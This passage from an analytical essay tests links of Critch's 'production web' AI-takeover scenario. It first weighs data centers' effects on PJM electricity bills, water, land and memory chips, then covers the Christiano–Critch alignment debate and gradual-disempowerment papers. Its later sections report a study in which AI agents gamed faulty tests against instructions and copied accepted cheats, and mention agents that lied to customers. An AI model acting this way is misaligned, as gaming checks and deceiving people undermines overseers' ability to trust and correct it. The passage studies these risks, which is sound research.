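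Capacity is a promise to be available. PJM pays power plants to be ready for the hours of highest demand, and it sets the payment in an auction a year or more ahead. Suppose customers need 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity and the auction price is $100 per megawatt. A data center adds 5 MW, and the last plant needed to cover it will accept no less than $130. The data center pays 5 × $130 = $650, which covers its own share. But the price has gone up for the other 100 MW too, so everyone else pays

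100 × ($130 − $100) = $3,000

more than before. Most of that goes to plants that already existed. It is supposed to attract new ones, which would bring the price down again.

Most of a grid's costs stay about the same however much power it carries, so a new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing those costs, or raise them by requiring new power lines.

### A household in PJM in 2026

An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, watches PJM's markets for unfair prices and bad rules. Its August 2026 *Market Monitor Report* breaks down the wholesale cost of power. The last column below shows the change for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (0.9 MWh) a month.

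| Part of the cost | January–July 2025, per MWh | January–July 2026, per MWh | Change | Household's change per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | $23.96 | $21.60 |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | $11.23 | $10.10 |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | $1.14 | $1.00 |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | $0.63 | $0.60 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | $36.96 | $33.30 |

Monitoring Analytics also calculated what power would have cost in 2026 if data centers had added nothing to capacity prices. The answer was $106.05 per MWh, so data centers accounted for $10.48, or 9 percent of the total. For the same household, that is

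$10.48 × 0.9 ≈ $9.43 a month.

This is an average for all customers. A household that runs its air conditioner hard on the hottest afternoons may account for more capacity, and one with a fixed-price contract may not pay the increase until the contract ends.

The $33.30 increase is the change from 2025 to 2026, while the $9.43 is the difference between 2026 and a hypothetical 2026 without data centers. Data centers were already raising capacity prices in the summer of 2025, so the $9.43 is not the part of the $33.30 increase that they caused.

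The $9.43 may also be too low, because it leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026), a trade news site, pointed out. Most of the increase was in energy. In the first half of 2026, more expensive fuel accounted for about 35 percent of the rise in energy prices, and penalty prices for overloaded power lines accounted for 45 percent. PJM's software applies such a penalty, normally $2,000 per MWh, when a line is at its limit and no power plant can relieve it. Some of these overloads occurred in Virginia's Data Center Alley, for several hours on 26 May, but those on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, which affect prices more, came mainly during a winter storm in January. Data centers also can't be blamed for penalties that PJM applies wrongly. Monitoring Analytics says PJM usually triggers the penalties by lowering a line's rated limit, and that about 94 percent of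 the penalties triggered this way are wrong.

### Paying for data centers that don't exist yet

Capacity auctions are based on forecasts of demand, so households can pay for a data center before anyone builds it. In the auction for the year starting in June 2028, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges, according to the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all charges. The data center demand included in the forecasts rose from about 7,900 MW for the earliest of those auctions to about 21,500 MW for the latest.

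Most of this money is for data centers that were forecast but not yet running. In the first three of the four auctions, they added $21.3 billion, according to an earlier study by the market monitor that Utility Dive reported on. All data centers together added $23.1 billion in those auctions.

Forecasts like these can be badly wrong because a developer may ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. In the fall of 2026, utilities in PJM lowered their forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to make up for a shortage, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought 630 MW might now be enough, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). In November, the market monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the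 forecast, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

### Whether PJM's own rules are to blame

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data about the chip and data center industries, blame PJM instead. They spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they estimate that errors in the model have cost PJM's 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, or about $180 each. Some SemiAnalysis customers would like data centers to escape blame, but the market monitor also criticizes PJM's rules.

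I don't think these estimates contradict each other.

The price depends on both demand and supply, so it would have been lower without the data centers, and also with more power plants or better rules. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, introducing a study it commissioned in 2026, likewise attributes rising prices to fast-growing demand combined with plant closures and slow construction.

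Slow construction has kept the price from correcting itself. In July 2026 the auction price hit its legal cap, but PJM's reserve shortage still grew, according to Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). New Jersey's regulator thinks a price guaranteed for only one year is too weak a reason to build a power plant.

### When large customers lower bills

In other places and years, large customers seem to have kept rates down. Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases. The California utility PG&E profits from the growth, but its calculation that every gigawatt of new data centers could cut its customers' bills by 1 or 2 percent is reasonable.

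Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million MWh, so each MWh carries $100 of fixed costs. A group of data centers buys another 2 million MWh. If serving them adds $100 million a year in fixed costs, everyone's share falls:

($1,000 million + $100 million) ÷ 12 million MWh ≈ $92 per MWh.

If serving the data centers adds $300 million, the share rises to about $108 per MWh. At $200 million, the share doesn't change, because the new customers cost as much per MWh as the old ones. If the utility spends $100 million on new lines and the data centers never arrive, the remaining customers pay $110 per MWh.

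So bills tend to fall where the grid has spare capacity, the expected data centers are actually built, and they pay for the equipment they need, but tend to rise where power plants are already scarce and new ones take years to build. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the Berkeley study mostly covers the period before June 2025, when PJM's higher capacity prices took effect. Virginia may have seen both effects. Its legislature's research commission concluded in 2024 that data centers had so far paid their share, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040, before inflation.

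Grids can also accommodate more data centers if the centers use less power when supply is tightest. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers were willing to give up 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly use.

### Water

American data centers consumed about 17.5 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, mostly by evaporating it to cool the computers, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Irrigation on American farms consumed about 73 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to a national survey by the US Geological Survey. At that rate, irrigation consumes the data centers' yearly total in about six hours. Power plants consumed far more water to supply the data centers, about 211 billion gallons, which is less than three days of irrigation.

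The comparison with farming is fair for a whole country but can mislead for a single town, because farms often take untreated water from a river or well, while many data centers buy drinking water from the same treatment plant as their neighbors. These data centers also need most of that water on the hottest days. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

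The most serious complaint comes from Newton County, Georgia, where a couple living near a Meta data center said their well began to fail after construction started. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which found the data center was unlikely to be the cause. An independent study would be more convincing, but one disputed well isn't evidence of a general shortage.

A data center can also reuse its cooling water or cool with air. This usually takes more electricity, so saving water in a dry town can add to demand on the grid.

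### Land and air

Meta's largest planned site, in Louisiana, covers about 2,250 acres and is meant to use at least 2 GW, or roughly 1,000 acres per gigawatt. At that rate, 100 GW of data centers would take 100,000 acres, less than 0.03 percent of American cropland. Powering them could take much more land. Solar panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average and need around 7 acres per megawatt, so matching 1 GW of constant demand over a year takes 4,000 MW of panels and 28,000 acres. Matching 100 GW would take 2.8 million acres, or about 0.7 percent of cropland. Gas plants need far less land but pollute the air.

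Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power a data center in Memphis before it had permits for them, and people living nearby objected to the pollution. The county approved 15 turbines in July 2025. Such a project can harm people even if they have enough food and water, and their anger is understandable.

The stories also mention oxygen, but powering data centers would use very little of the atmosphere's supply. Even if gas plants with an efficiency of 50 percent generated all 945 TWh that the International Energy Agency expects data centers to use in 2030, they would consume about half a billion tonnes of oxygen, less than a millionth of what is in the atmosphere.

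### Memory chips

Memory chips are the clearest case of data centers outbidding ordinary buyers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per unit of storage as the memory in a laptop. If a manufacturer moves 20 of every 100 silicon wafers to high-bandwidth memory, its output of ordinary memory falls by 20 percent. Its total output falls by about 13 percent, because those 20 wafers now yield as much storage as about 7 did before.

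New factories take years to build, so memory prices rose steeply from late 2025. Micron, one of the three big manufacturers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers and concentrate on larger customers. In February 2026 the research company IDC predicted that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13 percent that year because of the shortage. The shortage affects cheap phones most, because memory makes up more of their cost. This is more than an inconvenience for people who bank by phone, though most people can keep an old phone for another year.

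### Capital and the return on it

In early 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers. That is about 2 percent of American GDP, although they spend some of it abroad. Investors could have put some of this money into housing or power lines. But much of it comes from the companies' own profits, and nobody has cleanly measured how much the buildout has raised interest rates for other borrowers.

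The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had raised American output by about 0.3 percent so far, or 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. The effect is small compared with the spending because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company buys a $100 server from Taiwan and pays American electricians $30 to install it, American output rises by $30.

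In an economy of roughly $31 trillion, 0.3 percent is about $90 billion a year, or $700 per household. The PJM household above pays about $113 a year through capacity prices. The country may therefore gain more than its electricity customers lose, but the gains go mainly to builders, suppliers and shareholders, who are often not the people paying the higher bills.

### How often people say no

Americans can still stop a data center from being built. Heatmap, a news and data company that covers energy, counted at least 25 projects canceled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. It knew of 770 planned data centers, so developers canceled about three projects for every hundred planned. Only 99 of the 770 faced opposition, but about 40 percent of projects that faced sustained opposition were eventually canceled.

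Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, used a looser measure. It found that opponents had blocked or delayed about two thirds of the 30 projects they targeted between late March and June 2025. Delayed projects accounted for most of the affected investment, and these may still open.

Rejecting a project can also lead the developer to move or change it. Tucson's city council voted unanimously against one called Project Blue in August 2025, partly because of its water use. The developer continued outside the city with a design that needs much less water. This is a small example of the robustness Critch describes, although the opponents did get the planned water use reduced.

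Statewide bans are harder to pass. Maine's legislature approved a temporary ban on large data centers in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it.

Special electricity rates may have done more than refusals. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule requiring new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, presumably because developers gave up their least serious plans. The rule protects households from the $110 case above, in which the utility builds lines for customers who never arrive.

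PJM's members and regulators are arguing over similar protections. The market monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* reports that authorities have extended the cap on capacity prices for two more auctions and plan to charge utilities with data centers first for new supply. According to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026), consumer advocates from five states complain that a federal order still doesn't settle who pays for new transmission lines.

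PJM (2026) told Ohio legislators that if power ran short, data centers without their own supply would have to switch to backup generators before anyone cut power to homes. It aimed to have this rule in place by the end of 2026. For link 10 to hold, homes would have to lose power before these data centers did.

### Why the spending can't test the ending

People own the companies that build data centers. The race among frontier laboratories and the AI industry's circular deals add to the spending on data centers, but that spending would still collapse if customers lost interest. The companies in Critch's stories, by contrast, no longer need customers.

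An industry can use a lot of electricity under ordinary automation too, as aluminum smelters have for a century. A large data center industry is therefore about as likely under ordinary automation as under the production web story (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and even a much larger industry wouldn't be strong evidence for the story. The evidence would be stronger if a facility kept taking water or power after its owners, a court and the local utility had all tried to stop it.

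### Verdicts on link 10

The claim that data centers use resources others could use has *appeared*. This use is visible in electricity statistics and company accounts, but it is almost no evidence of whether the rest of the story will happen.

The claim that data centers and their power supply raise other people's prices has *appeared in part*. The evidence is good for electricity capacity in PJM and for memory chips, but weak for water and land. Some utilities' customers have probably paid less because of large new users. The verdict would change to *appeared* if independent monitors in several other regions found effects as large as PJM's.

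The claim that data centers and their power supply deprive people of a basic need is rated *not appeared*. Some people who live near data centers have had to put up with pollution, and a few blame the data centers for failing wells, but there is no sign that homes have gone without water or power at any scale so that data centers could keep running. Repeated cases of homes losing water or power for this reason would change the verdict.

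Link 10 is *not yet testable* because it depends on production that no longer needs people (link 7) and on authorities that can no longer stop it (link 8). Neither condition has been met.

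## Whether well-aligned AI systems would break the chain

The owners of an automated company need water, food and air, so software that did what they wanted presumably wouldn't let those run out. Link 9 (drift of the companies' objectives) is the step in Critch's stories where the software stops serving its owners, and researchers argued about it at length in the comments under his 2021 essay.

Their argument was about intent alignment, which is how much an AI system tries to do what the person or firm it works for wants. An accounting program can make mistakes and still be well aligned, but not if it hides them to get a better rating.

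### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought the stories described an ordinary failure of intent alignment. In Version 1a each company roughly maximizes production, and Christiano asked why it would do that if its software served its shareholders. A well-aligned company could be fully automated, trade within the production web and be as efficient as any other. Competition might force it to reinvest nearly everything for a long time, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds and could decide how to use them.

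Christiano had similar doubts about the later steps. If the directors couldn't tell what their company was doing, he argued, an aligned chief executive program would explain it to them. The machines in the story still manage to build factories and supply electricity, so aligned machines would work just as hard to secure food and oxygen if those ran short. He asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned company would make as it stopped benefiting people.

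Critch answered with the example of a company board and its automated chief executive. At first the directors meet with the software regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the software to do more without consulting them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they accept that to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop handing over decisions, but the boards fail to agree on this, and antitrust law may get in the way. The software has followed its instructions at every step, yet the company has moved away from what its directors want.

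Christiano considered such software plainly misaligned, because it keeps the directors content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and thought each board would accept a little misalignment, which would add up.

Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. If one team can complete a check-in within a couple of days, the software is only slightly misaligned, and the boards' failure to cooperate is the main problem. If it takes a large part of the effort spent training the software, the software is the main problem.

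The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, concluded that the story needs both failures and would not be very plausible if people fixed either one. Critch agreed. Much of the remaining dispute was about where new researchers would do the most good. Christiano favored alignment, and Critch favored work on how companies and countries can reach agreements.

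### How fast a careful owner falls behind

Critch feared that organizations whose only plan is to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, the average owner saves 99 percent of their income and a more generous one saves 95 percent. He estimated that the generous owner's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

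The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The generous owner's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and their share changes by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

So they lose about 31 percent of their share and become 6,900 times richer. (Christiano may have had a different model in mind. If owners spend part of their whole wealth, and not just of their income, each time the economy doubles, the factor is about 0.58, which is closer to his estimate.)

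The result depends heavily on how much the owner spends. Someone who saved 50 percent would become about 105 times richer, but their share of total wealth would fall to about 1 percent of what it was. That could be dangerous if they needed things that don't become more plentiful as the economy grows. If the price of farmland kept pace with total wealth, this owner could afford only about 1 percent as much land as before. Christiano expected the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable to be low enough to avoid this.

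His example also assumes that the software invests equally well for every owner, that it hands over the money when asked, and that nobody seizes it. The second assumption is close to assuming that the software is aligned.

Critch's own number illustrates why he thinks it unsafe to treat almost perfect alignment as perfect:

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If each step preserves 99.99 percent of the remaining alignment, practically nothing is left after a million steps. This assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody repairs them. If people restored full alignment after every 100 steps, it would never fall below about 99 percent. Critch would answer that competition makes companies give up such repairs. Neither calculation uses measured values, so they show each side's assumptions more than which side is right.

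Critch accepted that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny. He was more worried about small advantages early on. Suppose two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them cares more about efficiency and builds fully automated companies. Its country pulls ahead, and the other country lets a similar group grow to keep up. Each change is too small to prompt the leaders to negotiate.

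Christiano still didn't see why the efficient group would win. Critch suggested that producers in both countries would cooperate well because they want the same simple thing. But a company that freely shared its methods with foreign competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so Christiano saw no reason for producers to cooperate better than their countries do.

For link 9, the more important feature of the example is that the technology obeys its users. Perfect intent alignment wouldn't help if those users didn't mind losing control to machines. Better alignment is therefore a weaker answer to Critch's 2024 account, which includes successionists, than to the 2021 stories.

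### Advisers who tell the truth

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought that honest AI systems would stop the process by warning governments. An honest AI adviser would tell the leaders of the United States and China that humanity was approaching extinction and that they would die too. Those governments control a large part of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons. Because so few governments would have to agree, he compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war, which they have managed so far, rather than to climate change, where many countries have to make sacrifices for others. He made an exception for a world in which AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

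Critch disagreed. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out against its will. He gave at most about a 3 percent chance that a single AI system or group would take over the world. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, because researchers had become more willing to discuss such dangers and governments more willing to regulate. In 2024 he gave a figure of 50 percent, but for a somewhat different event.

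Another commenter suggested that honest advisers could still fail. Military AI systems could sincerely recommend a dangerous threat because they were worse at strategy than anyone realized, and a war could then move too fast for people to intervene. Shulman replied that leaders were unlikely to hand such decisions irreversibly to systems that incompetent, and that a system powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the danger.

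That answer is reasonable for nuclear weapons but less convincing for an economy, where no single decision looks fatal and the benefits come before the harms. Leaders would also have to act on what they hear, and fear of falling behind China has already made the US government reluctant to pause. But the government wasn't responding to news of an imminent catastrophe, so its reluctance is weak evidence of how governments would react to one.

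### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, extends the argument from companies to states and culture. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI replaces those people, the second reason disappears. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, for example, has less need to keep its citizens satisfied. When people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in the others, since companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

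The paper denies that aligning individual AI systems would be enough, as does its conference version, *Position*. One author later explained that organizations, not individuals, develop and use most AI. A system can be faithful to a company or ministry that is much less faithful to people than it seems.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He considers this the most likely outcome even if technical alignment work succeeds, and thinks it could happen without any AI system disobeying or rebelling. He also disputes the economist Tyler Cowen's view that people will control AI systems because they will own them. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems act independently because that is more efficient, and he expects those who don't to lose out. This is the control loop Critch described, and so far there is little sign of it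 among ordinary firms.

Tom Davidson gave the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people would lose their wages, but some would still own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. Davidson finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing if the AI is misaligned or if a small group of people ends up with nearly all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

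Control by a small group of owners would be very bad for most people, but the production web story ends in human extinction. The chain would break somewhere between links 8 and 10 because somebody with power would still need clean water. Intent alignment doesn't determine whether that person would protect anyone else's water.

Davidson also doubts that AI systems could stay slightly misaligned for long. Companies would have millions of them work on alignment. Systems aligned enough to try would make themselves better aligned. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be a more ordinary AI takeover. This directly challenges Critch's million small losses, because it predicts that alignment moves toward one extreme or the other.

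But Davidson's best case for the other side weakens Shulman's argument. In that scenario, about twenty frontier laboratories build models and hundreds of companies adapt them. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so those systems sell best and hardly anyone consults the honest advisers that exist. Some people still want the truth, but others take their warnings as an insult, and the share of the world's resources held by those who want the truth shrinks.

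Two participants in an online discussion of the paper reduced the dispute to a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, and team B does the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The participant defending the paper expected A to win. The other, a skeptic, replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can compete in the same way and let its people decide how to use the resources in the end, so B's chance of winning stays close to one half.

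If alignment isn't solved, B needs time to work on it. Suppose that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, spends one extra month on alignment, and has an even chance of success. It must start more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6, and the work must succeed. B's chance of winning with its people in charge is therefore

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6,

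a third of what it would otherwise be. The skeptic thinks B pays this price once. If B has to pay it again for every new generation of AI, which is closer to Critch's picture, its chances keep shrinking.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection. He points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, sometimes before the technology arrives. Opposition to data centers is a small example. The objection applies less well to Critch's story, since people in Version 1c do demand a shutdown and fail to get one. But they demand it very late, and Critch doesn't explain why nobody organizes effectively sooner.

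### Cheating that spreads between agents

Critch's reply to Christiano assumes that small departures from people's wishes can spread from one participant to the next. The best recent evidence on whether AI agents can spread them is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

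Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with several tests, one of them faulty, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it broke those rules to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's code, which an automatic check labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. Most of the increase came from a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

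Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and one agent in each network was set up to cheat. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12 percent.

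This looks a good deal like Critch's boards. Agents that rarely broke a rule on their own did so once they saw that others had got away with it, even with the same model and instructions. A warning also worked much better before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82 percent copied an accepted one. If companies behave similarly, regulators would need to object before a practice becomes profitable.

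Christiano could cite the same results to support his view. The agents disobeyed explicit instructions, which is a failure of intent alignment, and a better-aligned model resisted. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid mentions other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

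The cheating also tended not to last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had first seen an empty record. But the rate was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. For a company's objectives to drift, a change has to survive from one task to the next. The experiments had no owners, customers or rival firms, and all the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw.

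### While people still own and direct the firms

Ordinary companies can't settle the argument yet, because Christiano and Critch would both expect owners to correct today's software when it departs from their wishes, as it sometimes does. Agents in the business trials lied to customers and billed strangers, but the people in charge noticed and could switch them off. Christiano would expect correction because owners want the software to serve them, and Critch because the boards in his story give up their check-ins only after the meetings have become a serious disadvantage.

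Companies have not reached that point, and hardly any of the British firms surveyed about AI leave its output unchecked. The frontier laboratories are a partial exception, because some of their safety commitments now depend on what competitors do. That supports Critch's claim that companies accept more risk when they can't trust their rivals to hold back. It doesn't show that the laboratories' models have acquired objectives the laboratories can't change.

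The two views predict different outcomes if boards stopped checking because their rivals had. Christiano would be right if the software went on serving shareholders for years, paid them when they asked and told them about problems they hadn't noticed. Critch would be right if well-tested software moved steadily away from what the directors wanted, and each board could see this but couldn't slow down first without falling behind. Testing Shulman's argument would also require seeing whether AI advisers warned a government about such a drift and whether the government acted in time.

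### Verdict on link 9

Link 9 is *not yet testable* because it depends on companies without human decision-makers (link 4), which exist only in experiments. Agents depart from their instructions and can learn to do so from each other, but the link also requires that their owners can't correct them. The verdict would change to *appeared in part* if the owners of even a few ordinary companies found their software pursuing a goal the owners hadn't chosen, tried to change it and failed. It would change to *not appeared* if companies without human decision-makers became common and their owners could still redirect them and collect the profits.
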